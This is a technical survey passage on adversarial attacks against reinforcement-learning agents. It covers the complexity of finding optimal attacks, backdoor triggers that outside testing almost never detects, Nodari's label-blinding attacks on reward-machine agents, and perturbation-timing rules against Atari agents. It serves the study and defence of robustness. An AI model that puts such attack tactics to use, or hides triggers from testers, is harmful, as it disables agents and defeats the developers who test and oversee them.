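Computing each entry in the previous section's table of attack values requires comparing the true reading with the best false one. This is quick when there are nine possible wall readings. But if the victim sees through a camera and its policy is a neural network, finding the best false reading can be NP-hard even for a single step.

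Many networks consist of rectified linear units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such units can imitate logic. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. That is the rule for a 3-SAT clause, and replacing $x_2$ with $1 - x_2$ gives a negated variable. A few units per clause and one more to combine them produce a network that chooses "down" only if the input satisfies every clause. (Further units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) Asking whether any permitted image makes the network choose "down" is then as hard as 3-SAT. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete.

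This is consistent with the polynomial-time result, which measures time in the number of possible observations, since that number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In practice, attackers use the network's gradients to find an image that does damage, without knowing whether another image would do more.

### When the victim's memory is hidden

An attacker can track a victim's memory if it knows how the victim updates that memory and has seen everything the victim was shown. If the updates involve chance, or the attacker misses some of the inputs, it has to plan without knowing what the victim remembers, which makes its problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

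*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) established how hard such planning is. Planning takes polynomial time if the planner sees the full state, but it is NP-complete if the planner sees nothing and PSPACE-complete if it sees part of the state. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. The paper also shows that even after unlimited precomputation, a planner most likely can't carry out the optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while it runs.

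These theorems also apply to attacks, because any planning problem of this kind can be written as an attack on a victim with hidden memory. The contents of the victim's memory are the hidden state, the false readings are the planner's actions, and the victim's visible behaviour is what the planner observes. An attacker who injects disturbances but reads nothing, like the most restricted one that Andam and colleagues studied, corresponds to a planner who observes nothing.

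If the attack has no time limit, the problem can become *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. This follows from a theorem about probabilistic automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read one symbol at a time and move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. Nasu and Honda proved in 1969 that it is undecidable whether some sequence of symbols brings such a machine into a chosen state with a probability above a given threshold. Rote shows in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* that this holds even for a machine with seven states and a threshold of 1/7, where everything is fixed in advance except the probabilities of the starting states.

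In the attack version, the machine is a victim whose memory can be in one of seven states, and the symbols are false readings. No algorithm can determine, for every such victim, whether some sequence of false readings makes it fail more than one time in seven, even if the attacker knows all the probabilities.

The proof encodes the Post correspondence problem, an undecidable word puzzle. Given a list of word pairs, the task is to find a sequence of pairs whose left-hand words, joined together, spell the same string as the right-hand words. For example, the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a) have a solution, since a + ba and ab + a both give "aba". Rote treats the two strings as decimal fractions and builds an automaton whose chance of ending in the chosen state falls as the squared difference between them grows. That chance exceeds 1/7 only if the strings match.

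In this construction, a match raises the probability above 1/7 by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the length of the solution. For "aba" the increase is already well below $10^{-15}$, too small to matter to an attacker. But undecidability doesn't depend on such tiny margins. No algorithm can always distinguish victims whose probability of failure can be brought arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing the right sequence from victims that no sequence makes fail more than half the time.

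A time limit makes the problem decidable, because the attacker can calculate the result of every possible sequence of actions. Discounting helps in a similar way if the attacker accepts a small error, since rewards far in the future hardly count. For attacks judged by their long-run average, *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) identifies a class of ergodic systems for which approximation is decidable. Ergodic roughly means that the influence of the distant past fades.

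An attacker restricted to simple rules can apply a given rule quickly, but finding the best rule of that size may still be infeasible. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* examines planning with partial observation over a finite number of steps, where the policy must have a short description. Calculating how well one such policy does is complete for PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP problem is deciding whether a randomised computation succeeds more than half the time. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing a solution and using the power of PP to check it.

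### A victim with a secret sequence

All the attackers so far had enough information about the victim to calculate the best attack, but the calculation was hard. An attacker facing a true black box may not have that information.

Suppose that a victim's sensor has four possible readings and that each episode lasts ten steps. The victim fails its task only if the attacker shows it one particular sequence of ten readings. Until the last step, it behaves the same whatever it sees. The attacker knows all this except which of the $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences causes the failure.

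Each failed trial rules out one sequence and gives no information about the others. If every sequence is equally likely, no method of choosing trials beats trying the sequences one by one in any order, without repeats. Until the attack succeeds, the attacker always gets the same response, so it could have written down its list of trials beforehand. The first $k$ entries contain the right sequence with probability at most $k/4^{10}$. This bound holds for every list, so picking the list at random does no better. After 1,000 trials the chance of success is less than 0.1 per cent. On average the search takes about 524,000 trials, or about six days at one trial per second. At the same rate, a sequence of twenty readings would take more than 17,000 years on average.

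No amount of computing power changes these numbers. But a white-box attacker can read the sequence from the victim's program, so finding the best attack takes no effort. Theorists who study how to learn an unknown automaton, or how to play repeated games against an unknown opponent, use the same construction and often call it a combination lock.

The example is consistent with the theorem that an attacker can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of trials, because that theorem assumes the attacker sees the state. Here the state includes the victim's memory, which the attacker cannot see. The victim is very simple, and its memory needs only twelve possible contents, one for each number of correct readings so far, from zero to ten, and one to record a mistake. If it hesitated visibly after each correct reading, the attacker could find the sequence one position at a time, with at most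 four trials for each, or 40 in all. The size of the search therefore depends much more on what the attacker can observe than on how complicated the victim is.

The rules of the trials also matter, though much less. If the victim fails when the sequence appears anywhere in a continuous stream of readings, the attacker can overlap its attempts. A de Bruijn sequence fits every string of ten readings into 1,048,585 readings, whereas testing each string separately would take about ten times as many.

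Victims with secret triggers do exist. Mohammadi and colleagues mention research on *backdoors*, which an attacker hides in a policy during training, including some that an opponent can trigger through its actions. Whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger, but a developer who tests the finished policy from outside is in the same position as the attacker with a million sequences to try. A thousand clean test runs would tell the developer almost nothing about whether such a trigger exists.

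### Too many states to list

The curse of dimensionality affects even an attacker who knows and sees everything. Suppose that the sixteen-square grid has 30 doors, each open or closed, and that the robot opens and closes them as it goes. A page of text can describe this environment completely, but the attacker's table needs a row for every combination of the robot's position and the doors' states. That makes $16 \times 2^{30}$, or about 17 billion, rows, and each further door doubles the number. With 100 doors, the table needs about $2 \times 10^{31}$ rows.

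Planning time that is polynomial in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the length of the description. A particular environment may allow a shortcut, for instance if most doors are far from the robot's route, but no shortcut works for every environment. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that if a very compact description replaces the list of states, the optimal policy provably cannot be computed in time polynomial in the size of that description.

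The NP-hardness results all rely on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP to show that a problem is intractable. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability* notes that EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is known to contain problems outside P. This makes EXP provably intractable, which has not been proved for NP or PSPACE.

The best attack can be simple even when the table is large. "Always report a wall on the right" might be optimal in the grid with 100 doors, and an attacker could find it by chance in an afternoon. But the attacker can't, in general, check that no other attack does better. This is one reason a simple rule may be a much better attack than its lack of a guarantee suggests.

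### The defender's side

McMahan and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard. The hardness comes from attacks on observations, because a victim with falsified readings no longer sees the true state. Even if the attack is fixed and the victim knows exactly how it works, choosing the best response means solving a POMDP, and the victim also has to cope with an attacker who adapts.

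The attacker's problem can be easier to compute than the developer's. In a fully visible environment of moderate size, the attacker can compute in polynomial time the best way to falsify a fixed victim's readings, while the victim's developer may be unable to compute a policy that withstands such attacks.

The developer's problem becomes easy again if the attacker can't falsify what the victim sees. For a fully visible environment and episodes of limited length, McMahan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that works backwards from the last step. For each action the victim could take, the algorithm calculates how the attacker would respond, then picks the action with the best result for the victim. It repeats this for each earlier step, using the results from the later ones. Because the attacker sees the victim's action before responding, the victim gains nothing by choosing at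 random, so the algorithm only needs to compare single actions.

They tested their defence on the grid with lava. The new policy steered the robot through the gap between the two regions where the attacker could act, and it scored 3, the same as without an attacker. This grid happened to have a safe route of the same length, so the result is weak evidence of how much a good defence usually lowers the score.

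A developer could also leave the policy as it is and try to certify that no attack works. For a neural network and a single step, the developer must show that no permitted image makes the network choose a harmful action. This is the attacker's NP-complete question with yes and no swapped, so the developer has to rule out every permitted image, while the attacker can stop at the first one that works.

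### Does hardness keep victims safe?

A victim is not necessarily safe just because the best attack on it is NP-hard to find. Some researchers who study elections once hoped that this kind of hardness might protect elections. Voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, but for some voting rules it is NP-hard to work out which false ballots a group should cast.

Under the veto rule, for example, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. If voters have different weights, a group that supports one of three candidates has to split its weights between the two rivals so that both get enough vetoes. Dividing a list of numbers into two sets with large enough sums is a well-known NP-hard problem. But with many voters of varied weights, usually either many splits work or it is obvious that none can. Walsh found in 2009 that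 manipulating this rule was easy in almost all the elections he generated. It became hard when the other votes were strongly correlated and left the race evenly balanced, but adding one voter who voted at random made it easy again. Conitzer and Sandholm had already shown in 2006 that no voting rule with certain natural properties can be hard to manipulate in most elections.

Nobody has shown that attacks on artificial agents follow the same pattern, but the hardness proofs give little reason to expect otherwise. They rely on environments built to encode a puzzle, with states for clauses or for copies of items, and few real tasks look like that. Mohammadi and colleagues followed their hardness theorem with algorithms that found low-cost attacks in their test environments. One was a small navigation task where the peer always goes left by default and the attacker wants the victim to learn to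 go right everywhere. Another was a warehouse with ten possible stock levels, where the attacker controls demand and the victim decides how much to buy. Their search improves the peer's policy in small steps, and on an ordinary laptop 200 steps took about eight seconds for the navigation task and a minute and a half for the warehouse. The search may miss the lowest-cost attack, and it can fail even when an attack exists. The results show that the theorem doesn't rule out finding low-cost attacks in particular environments, but these tasks are too small to show much about attacks on large systems.

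An attacker can succeed without the optimal attack. Banihashem and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to get anywhere near the smallest reward change that steers an agent into a set of acceptable policies, but they also showed that steering it there is always possible. The attacker picks any policy from the set and attaches a large enough reward to its actions. This change may be 63 times larger than necessary, which matters only if large changes get noticed.

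The secret sequence gives much better protection because it is hard to find on average, not just in the worst case. Passwords work for the same reason. However, the calculation assumes that the sequence was drawn at random and that the victim reveals nothing about it during the search. An agent's ordinary weaknesses come from its training rather than a random draw. They may be common, or resemble the weaknesses of other agents trained on the same task. An attacker with a substitute agent or a few recordings could then find one long before searching a million sequences.

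## An experiment with ranking and timing rules: hiding events from reward-machine agents

An attacker who can't compute the best attack may still do damage by watching the victim and then following a simple rule. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Brescia, tried this on agents that use a *reward machine* to track their progress through a task. The attacker hides events from the machine, so the agent loses track of where it is in the task. Some agents then failed every time, while others were barely affected.

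### Reward machines in Cookie World

In Cookie World, one of Nodari's test environments, a hallway connects three rooms. The agent starts in the hallway and has to press a button in room 3. A cookie then appears at random in room 0 or room 2, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for eating it. If the agent presses the button again, the cookie disappears and a new one appears in either room. The agent sees only the room it is in, so from the hallway it can't tell whether there is a cookie. Without some kind of memory, it wouldn't know whether to head for the button or the cookie.

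A reward machine provides that memory. It is a small finite-state machine whose states stand for stages of the task, and whose transitions determine the rewards. The one for Cookie World has five states:

| State | What it stands for | What moves the machine on |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | There is no cookie yet | The agent presses the button |
| $u_1$ | There is a cookie, but the agent doesn't know where | The agent sees the cookie, or finds one of the two rooms empty |
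| $u_2$ | The cookie is in room 0 | The agent eats the cookie |
| $u_3$ | The cookie is in room 2 | The agent eats the cookie |
| $u_4$ | The task is complete | |

The machine gets all its information from a *labelling function*, which turns what the agent has just seen and done into a set of events, such as "room 3, button pressed". This set is the *label* for that step. If the machine is in state $u_t$ and the label is $\sigma_t$, the next state is

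$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t),$$

where $\delta_u$ is the machine's list of transitions. Every label in Cookie World contains a room number. It may also contain any of four other events: the button is in view, the cookie is in view, the agent has pressed the button, or the agent has eaten the cookie.

Nodari's agents learned a separate neural network for each state of the machine, so if the machine is in the wrong state, the wrong network controls the agent. For example, if the agent presses the button but the label omits this, the machine stays in $u_0$ and the agent keeps looking for a button to press while the cookie sits in another room.

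The attacker in the thesis sits between the labelling function and the reward machine, and can read and change the labels. Nodari argues that this is realistic when the labelling function is a separate program, such as an image-recognition service that the agent contacts over a network. The victim has finished training, and the attacker's only goal is to make it fail. The attacker doesn't know the victim's policy or the structure of its reward machine. Nodari calls this a black-box attack but concedes the term is debatable, since one could count the labelling function as part of the agent.

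A *hallucination attack* may replace the true label with any set of events. Cookie World has eight events, so the attacker can choose from $2^8 = 256$ labels at every step. A *blinding attack* may only remove events, so the false label must be a subset of the true one. If the true label is "room 3, button pressed", the attacker has four options, including leaving it unchanged. Nodari tried only random hallucination attacks but developed blinding attacks in detail.

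### Giving up on the best attack

Nodari gives several reasons for not looking for the optimal attack. If a reward machine contains a loop, the number of paths through it may be infinite. Even if the number is finite, simulating the paths would take too much computation. An attacker would also need to know the victim's policy and reward machine, so the attack would no longer be black-box. Nodari asserts the computing requirements without proving or measuring them.

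Computing isn't the obstacle in these environments. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the number of paths is finite, and an attacker can solve its own MDP with a table of values instead of listing every path. If Cookie World has 100 squares and the cookie is either absent or on one of 20 squares, the world has 100 × 21 = 2,100 possible situations. Multiplying by five for the reward machine's states and by 500 for the steps gives a table of 5.25 million entries, each with a handful of subsets to compare.

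The objection about knowledge is valid, because computing the optimal blinding attack requires the victim's policy, which the attacker in the scenario doesn't have. But Nodari had trained the victims and could have computed that attack for comparison. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the possible damage the simple rules achieved.

### Ranking what to hide

Nodari's attacker first watches a number of labels without interfering and lists every different one it sees. It then ranks them by three criteria, using each later criterion only to break ties in the earlier ones:

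1. **Reliability:** prefer the label that appeared at least once in the most episodes.
2. **Early appearance:** prefer the label that appeared at the earliest step.
3. **Rarity:** prefer the label that appeared the fewest times overall.

Reliability comes first because a label that appears in one episode out of ten leaves the attacker with nothing to hide in the other nine. Early appearance matters because an early mistake has more time to do harm. A rare label probably gives the victim more information than a common one. Nodari admits that each criterion is debatable, and that a different order might work better in another environment.

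Here is how the ranking might work after ten episodes in Cookie World, with made-up numbers and an agent that always checks room 2 first:

| Label | Episodes in which it appears | First step | Total appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 10 | 1 | 190 |
| Room 3, button in view | 10 | 8 | 70 |
| Room 3, button pressed | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Room 2, nothing else | 5 | 24 | 15 |
| Room 2, cookie in view | 5 | 24 | 25 |
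| Room 0, cookie in view | 5 | 30 | 40 |

The first three labels tie on reliability. The attacker chooses the hallway label because it appears at the first step, so it doesn't need to compare rarity. If rarity came before early appearance in the ranking, the attacker would choose "button pressed" instead.

The pseudocode in the thesis contains a mistake at this point. It sets every label's early-appearance score to 0, then repeatedly replaces the score with the smaller of the old score and the current step. Steps are numbered from 1, so every score stays at 0 and can't break a tie. The pseudocode also seems to sort by rarity twice and never by early appearance. An attacker that followed it exactly would rank the labels by reliability and then rarity, and would hide the button press. In Nodari's experiments, the attacker hid the hallway label, so the program used almost certainly differed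 from the printed version.

The attacker can treat whole labels as targets or single events within them. Nodari tested both versions, and they gave identical results throughout.

### Three rules for when to hide it

The *all-instances* rule hides the target every time it appears until the episode ends. The *first-stream* rule hides only the first unbroken run. If the target appears at steps 4, 5, 6 and 20, the first-stream rule hides it only at steps 4, 5 and 6. Nodari preferred the first-stream rule to hiding a single label because an agent often stays in the same place for several steps, so the label would appear again at the next step and undo the attack.

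Under the *triggered-stream* rule, each time the target appears, the attacker hides that run with probability $p$ and then stops for good. Otherwise it waits for the next one. The chance of starting at the $k$-th opportunity is $p(1-p)^{k-1}$, so on average the attack begins at opportunity number $1/p$. Nodari used trigger chances of 30, 40 and 50 per cent, which give averages of 3.3, 2.5 and 2. These averages assume that opportunities keep coming. If the target appears only once in an episode, an attacker with a trigger chance of 30 per cent does nothing in 70 per cent of such episodes.

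Nodari combined the same timing rules with a second attack, *edge-blinding*, which targets a transition of the reward machine instead of a label. The attacker removes events only when they would trigger that transition, which avoids removing labels that make no difference. This requires knowing the machine's current state at every step, so edge-blinding is a grey-box attack, as Nodari acknowledges. A variant called *state-blinding* targets every transition that leads into a chosen state.

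### The victims, and what random noise did to them

The other two environments use the same map as Cookie World. In Keys World, two locked doors block the way to a goal in room 3, and the agent must fetch two keys, one at a time, from rooms 0 and 2. Its reward machine has eight states. In Symbol World, room 3 displays an instruction to collect one of three symbols from room 0, from room 2 or from either. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the correct symbol and −1 for a wrong one. This machine has eleven states, including one for each of the nine possible instructions. In all three worlds, each move has a 10 per cent chance of a random outcome.

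Nodari gave every agent a hand-made reward machine that fitted its task perfectly, and trained twenty agents per world. Ten were regular agents, and the other ten learned with *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards during training whenever the agent makes progress through the machine. Nodari ran every attack on each agent for 1,000 episodes. Without an attack, the agents completed their task in every episode, taking about 36 steps in Cookie World, 65 in Keys World and 19 in Symbol World.

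However, Nodari ran these tests on only one of the ten regular Keys World agents, because it was the only one that had learned a sound policy. Most of the ten had learned to walk into a wall in certain squares and wait for a random move to free them. This worked during training, when the agents also explored at random, but in testing the ten agents together succeeded only about 30 per cent of the time. A thousand episodes give a precise picture of how the one remaining agent behaves, but little evidence of how other agents trained in the same way would respond.

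Before trying the ranking, Nodari altered labels at random. When half of all labels lost some or all of their events, the regular agents failed in 11.71 per cent of episodes in Cookie World, 59.10 per cent in Keys World and none in Symbol World. Random hallucinations at the same rate were much more harmful: the agents failed in 54.82, 80.90 and 7.13 per cent of episodes, respectively.

Symbol World agents are hard to disturb because almost nothing that happens after the machine registers the instruction can change their goal. But a false event at that moment can send the agent after the wrong symbol, which is how all the failures (7.13 per cent) happened. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023) describes a case in which one false label changes the requested symbol, so the agent is bound to fail even if all later labels are correct.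 The paper's success rates for Cookie World and Symbol World match the thesis's failure rates exactly, so the two publications evidently report the same experiment and don't independently confirm each other.

### Failures and tampering

The table gives the failure rate for the two simplest timing rules, with the tampering rate in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Victims | Event-blinding, all instances | Event-blinding, first stream | Edge-blinding, all instances | Edge-blinding, first stream |
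|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World, regular | 80.00 (88.87) | 70.00 (73.58) | 100.00 (73.44) | 0.00 (2.68) |
| Cookie World, reward-shaped | 20.50 (58.36) | 0.50 (15.65) | 100.00 (93.00) | 0.00 (2.71) |
| Keys World, regular (one agent) | 100.00 (100.00) | 100.00 (100.00) | 100.00 (63.93) | 66.40 (0.19) |
| Keys World, reward-shaped | 95.24 (86.08) | 0.00 (4.95) | 57.29 (85.91) | 4.34 (0.82) |
| Symbol World, regular | 70.11 (98.87) | 39.52 (53.69) | 11.57 (73.17) | 0.00 (0.62) |
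| Symbol World, reward-shaped | 47.35 (98.26) | 0.00 (22.88) | 11.45 (76.93) | 0.00 (0.61) |

"Event-blinding", the attack that uses the ranking of labels, targeted the label of an empty room in all three worlds. Nodari deduced this because hiding whole labels had the same effect as hiding single events, which is only possible if the target label contains a single event. A label contains a single event only when the agent is in an empty room.

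In Keys World the room was clearly the hallway. The attacker tampered with 100 per cent of the labels there, which means the agent never left the room it started in. The ranking almost automatically selects the hallway because every episode starts there, so its label has a perfect score for reliability and the best possible score for early appearance.

The same choice explains the heavy tampering. A label that appears in every episode often appears at most of the steps within it, and the ranking uses rarity only as a last resort. Once the victim is stuck in the hallway, every further step produces another hallway label to hide. Even the first-stream rule then keeps hiding labels until the episode ends, because the first run of hallway labels is never interrupted. A monitor that only counted missing room numbers would detect such an attack within a few steps.

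It isn't obvious why hiding the hallway label should do any harm. None of the transitions that Nodari describes depends on it, so the machine should end up in the same state either way. The agents' networks may have received the labels as an input alongside the machine's state. An empty label would then not have appeared in training, when every label contained a room number. The results for the regular Cookie World agents fit this guess. Their failure rates were exactly 80.00 and 70.00 per cent, as one would expect if eight of the ten agents always got stuck under one timing rule and seven under the other, while the rest never did. If so, the attack exploited how particular networks responded to an unfamiliar input, and had little to do with the reward machine.

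### Did the ranking pick good targets?

Nodari never ran the same attack on the second-ranked label or a random one, so the experiment shows what happens when an attacker hides an empty room, but not whether the ranking chooses better than chance. Two comparisons in the thesis give some idea of whether it does.

The first comparison is with random noise. Nodari concludes that event-blinding did better than random blinding, which holds for most of the regular agents. In Cookie World, dropping events from half of all labels at random caused 11.71 per cent of episodes to fail, whereas hiding the top-ranked label in a single run caused 70 per cent to fail, at a tampering rate of 73.58 per cent. Against the reward-shaped Keys World agents, however, random blinding often did better. At a tampering rate of 50 per cent, it caused 63.57 per cent of episodes to fail. The ranking combined with a trigger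 chance of 30 per cent altered 58.90 per cent of labels but caused only 17.04 per cent of episodes to fail. With the first-stream rule, the ranking altered 4.95 per cent of labels and caused no failures, while random blinding at 5 per cent caused 5.40 per cent of episodes to fail.

Edge-blinding in Cookie World hid the button press. Under the all-instances rule, this made every regular agent fail in every episode and took less tampering than hiding the hallway. An attacker without grey-box knowledge could do exactly the same thing by hiding the "button pressed" label whenever it appears, because every such label would trigger the target transition while the machine is stuck in $u_0$. The label was on the black-box attacker's list, but the ranking did not select it. The faulty pseudocode, which ranks by reliability and then rarity, would have selected it.

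### Hiding a single transition

Under edge-blinding with the first-stream rule, the regular Keys World agent failed in 66.40 per cent of episodes, although the attacker altered only 0.19 per cent of its labels. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the attacker altered fewer than one label per episode on average. By Nodari's "impact score", which combines failures and tampering, one-off attacks of this kind did far better than any other attack in the thesis.

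In Cookie World, the same rule caused no failures. The victim presses the button, the reward machine doesn't register it, and the victim steps away and presses again. The attack is over by then, so the second press registers. Hiding an event once is harmless if the agent can easily make it happen again. Some events in Keys World can't recur within an episode (for instance, an open door can't be opened again), which may be why one hidden label did so much damage there. Nodari doesn't identify which transition the attacker targeted.

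Against the ten reward-shaped Keys World agents, the attack caused only 4.34 per cent of episodes to fail, at a tampering rate of 0.82 per cent. Nodari credits reward shaping with making agents more robust. That may be right, but these ten agents are compared with a single regular agent, the only one of ten to succeed, so the vulnerability may be specific to that agent.

The 66.40 per cent failure rate in Keys World is also puzzling, because it was exactly the same under the first-stream rule and at all three trigger chances of the triggered-stream rule, for both edge-blinding and state-blinding. An attacker that often stays idle should cause fewer failures, as it did with tampering in Cookie World. The victim there presses the button about once per episode, and trigger chances of 30, 40 and 50 per cent reduced the tampering rate from 2.68 per cent to 0.84, 1.12 and 1.39 per cent, roughly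 in proportion to the trigger chance.

At a trigger chance of 30 per cent, edge-blinding altered 0.13 per cent of the labels. That is at most about 0.65 labels per episode, slightly fewer than the 0.664 failures per episode. So either nearly every failure resulted from a single hidden label and the attacker hid no labels in nearly all the successful episodes, or some episodes failed for another reason. Nodari doesn't discuss this. The result needs repeating with more agents before anyone relies on it.

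A higher tampering rate may not mean that an agent is more robust. Hiding every button press made both kinds of Cookie World agent fail every time, with a tampering rate of 73.44 per cent for regular agents and 93.00 per cent for reward-shaped ones. Nodari counts the higher rate as a sign that the reward-shaped agents were more robust. But under this rule the attacker acts only when the victim presses the button, so the reward-shaped agents may simply have pressed it more often while they were stuck.

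Edge-blinding has a limited effect in Symbol World for a different reason. Each episode gives one of nine equally likely instructions, and each instruction has its own transition in the machine. An attacker who hides one of these transitions can disrupt only the episodes with that instruction, or one in nine (11.1 per cent). The measured failure rates were 11.57 and 11.45 per cent. All these failures were timeouts, as expected from an agent still waiting for its instruction.

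This ceiling applies only to attackers who pick one of the nine instructions and stick to it. Nodari applies it to every type of blinding attack, but event-blinding made the regular Symbol World agents fail in 70.11 per cent of episodes. Nodari's framework also allows several targets at once, and an attacker who hid all nine transitions could affect every episode.

### Learning from labels that may be wrong

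Researchers were already studying unreliable labels before Nodari's attacks, mainly because real sensors make mistakes. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that can't reliably detect a red light when slush covers its camera. The paper treats the problem as a POMDP in which the agent can't directly observe the state of its own reward machine.

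In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) built a method for agents that have to learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their agent keeps a probability for each state of the machine instead of assuming it knows the current one. It calculates these probabilities using Bayes' rule and the rates at which each sensor misses events or reports false ones.

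Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through an example. An agent has to fetch coffee in an office of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor detects a coffee machine 99 per cent of the time when there is one, and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when there isn't. If the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the report is true is

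$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

The agent therefore assigns a probability of about 0.65 to having coffee and 0.35 to still needing it, and its policy takes both possibilities into account.

To learn the machine, the agent turns each uncertain sequence of labels into several possible definite ones. A logic-programming system then searches for a simple machine that explains most of them, with a penalty for any it leaves unexplained. The agent learns its policy at the same time. When the machine too often fails to predict how episodes end, the agent discards it and learns another. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain whether an episode ended in success.

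In the 2024 experiments, agents with learned reward machines often did as well as agents with hand-made ones, in a comparable number of episodes. When all three relevant sensors were noisy, the method worked reliably as long as their reports were right at least about 75 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, training didn't finish within 24 hours.

In 2026, Parac and colleagues extended the method to neural-network policies and to a world of moving balls that the agent has to touch in a certain order. They compared it with an earlier method that treats every label as correct. The earlier method mostly did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. The new method solved nearly all the tasks even when sensors were only 80 per cent accurate. With all three sensors noisy, the learned machines did better than the hand-made one. In the hand-made machine, small probabilities that the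 task was already finished added up over an episode and ended it too early. The learned machines slowed this build-up.

Long tasks remain difficult. When the agent had to visit a series of places with sensors that were 80 per cent accurate, it did well with up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. To learn the right machine, the agent needs to see successful episodes with no wrong labels, and these become rarer as the task gets longer.

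Tracking probabilities in this way should protect an agent better against invented events than against hidden ones. In the coffee example, the agent has considerable doubt when coffee is reported but almost none when it isn't. If an attacker hides the coffee label, the same formula gives a probability of only 0.0002 that the agent has reached a coffee machine. Even with a sensor that is 80 per cent accurate in both directions, the probability is below 0.005, because very few squares have a coffee machine. The agent would be nearly as sure of the wrong answer as one that trusts its labels completely.

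Training with noisy sensors might still help, since an agent that has often missed an event may learn to go back and try again. The Cookie World agents escaped the first-stream attack this way. But sensor noise is random, while an attacker can hide the same event every time. In 2024, Parać and colleagues listed a test against Nodari's attacks as future work, but none of the six research questions in the 2026 paper involves an attacker.

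## Experiments on when to disturb a deep reinforcement learning agent

Nodari's attacker waited for a chosen label and had no measure of how much a mistake would harm the victim at that moment. An attacker who can read the victim's neural network could instead wait until a mistake would do a lot of harm. Researchers tested several timing rules of this kind between 2017 and 2022, mostly on agents that play old Atari video games. These results are now dated because the victims were small networks in simple games, but newer work still starts from the same formulation of the problem.

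### Waiting for a strong preference

The attack that Huang and colleagues published in 2017 disturbed every image the victim saw. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, considered this wasteful and easy to detect. In Pong, where the victim moves a bat to return a ball, a false image does no harm while the ball is far away, but it can cost a point when the ball is about to arrive. They allowed the attacker to disturb at most $\Gamma$ images in an episode of $L$ steps, and wrote the best attack as

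$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R_1(\bar{s}_1,\dots,\bar{s}_L), \qquad \bar{s}_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \qquad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma.$$

Here $s_t$ is the true image at step $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the disturbance. The switch $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker uses the disturbance and 0 otherwise, and $R_1$ is the victim's expected total reward.

Lin and colleagues didn't try to solve this problem. It mixes yes-or-no choices with continuous ones, each image depends on everything before it, and the problem's size grows exponentially with $L$. Working backwards through a table of situations would avoid listing every schedule, but the table would be too large for these victims, whose input was four images of 84 by 84 pixels at a time.

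Their simple rule measures how strongly the victim prefers one action over another. The attacker acts at step $t$ if

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t) \ge \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. Here is the calculation for two made-up moments in Pong:

| Situation | Up | Stay | Down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to arrive | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
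| Ball far away | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the attacker acts only in the first situation. It then looks for a small change to the image that makes the victim choose "down", its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues kept the change to each pixel below about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on a scale of 256 shades of grey.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule in five games: Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. Some victim agents had been trained with the A3C algorithm, which learns action probabilities directly. Others had been trained with DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action. The researchers converted these estimates, called *Q-values*, into probabilities before applying the rule. On average, attacking at 25 per cent of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking at every step.

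This doesn't show that the rule picks good moments, because the paper doesn't report what happens if the attacker disturbs a random quarter of the steps. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) provides a partial check by comparing the preference-gap rule with a "uniform" attacker whose timing ignores the victim. Half of the score is the share of the victim's reward that the attack destroys. The other half is the share of attacks that change the victim's action, minus the share of steps attacked. An attacker who acts at every step can't score above 0.5. The uniform attacker usually scored higher than that, so it must have skipped some steps.

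With all three methods Li and colleagues used to create the disturbances, the preference-gap rule scored higher than the uniform attacker in Pong, Seaquest and Boxing, and lower in Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby. The choice of method could matter more than the timing. In Pong, the rule scored 0.87 with a method that takes repeated small steps along the network's gradient, but only 0.07 with the method Lin and colleagues had used.

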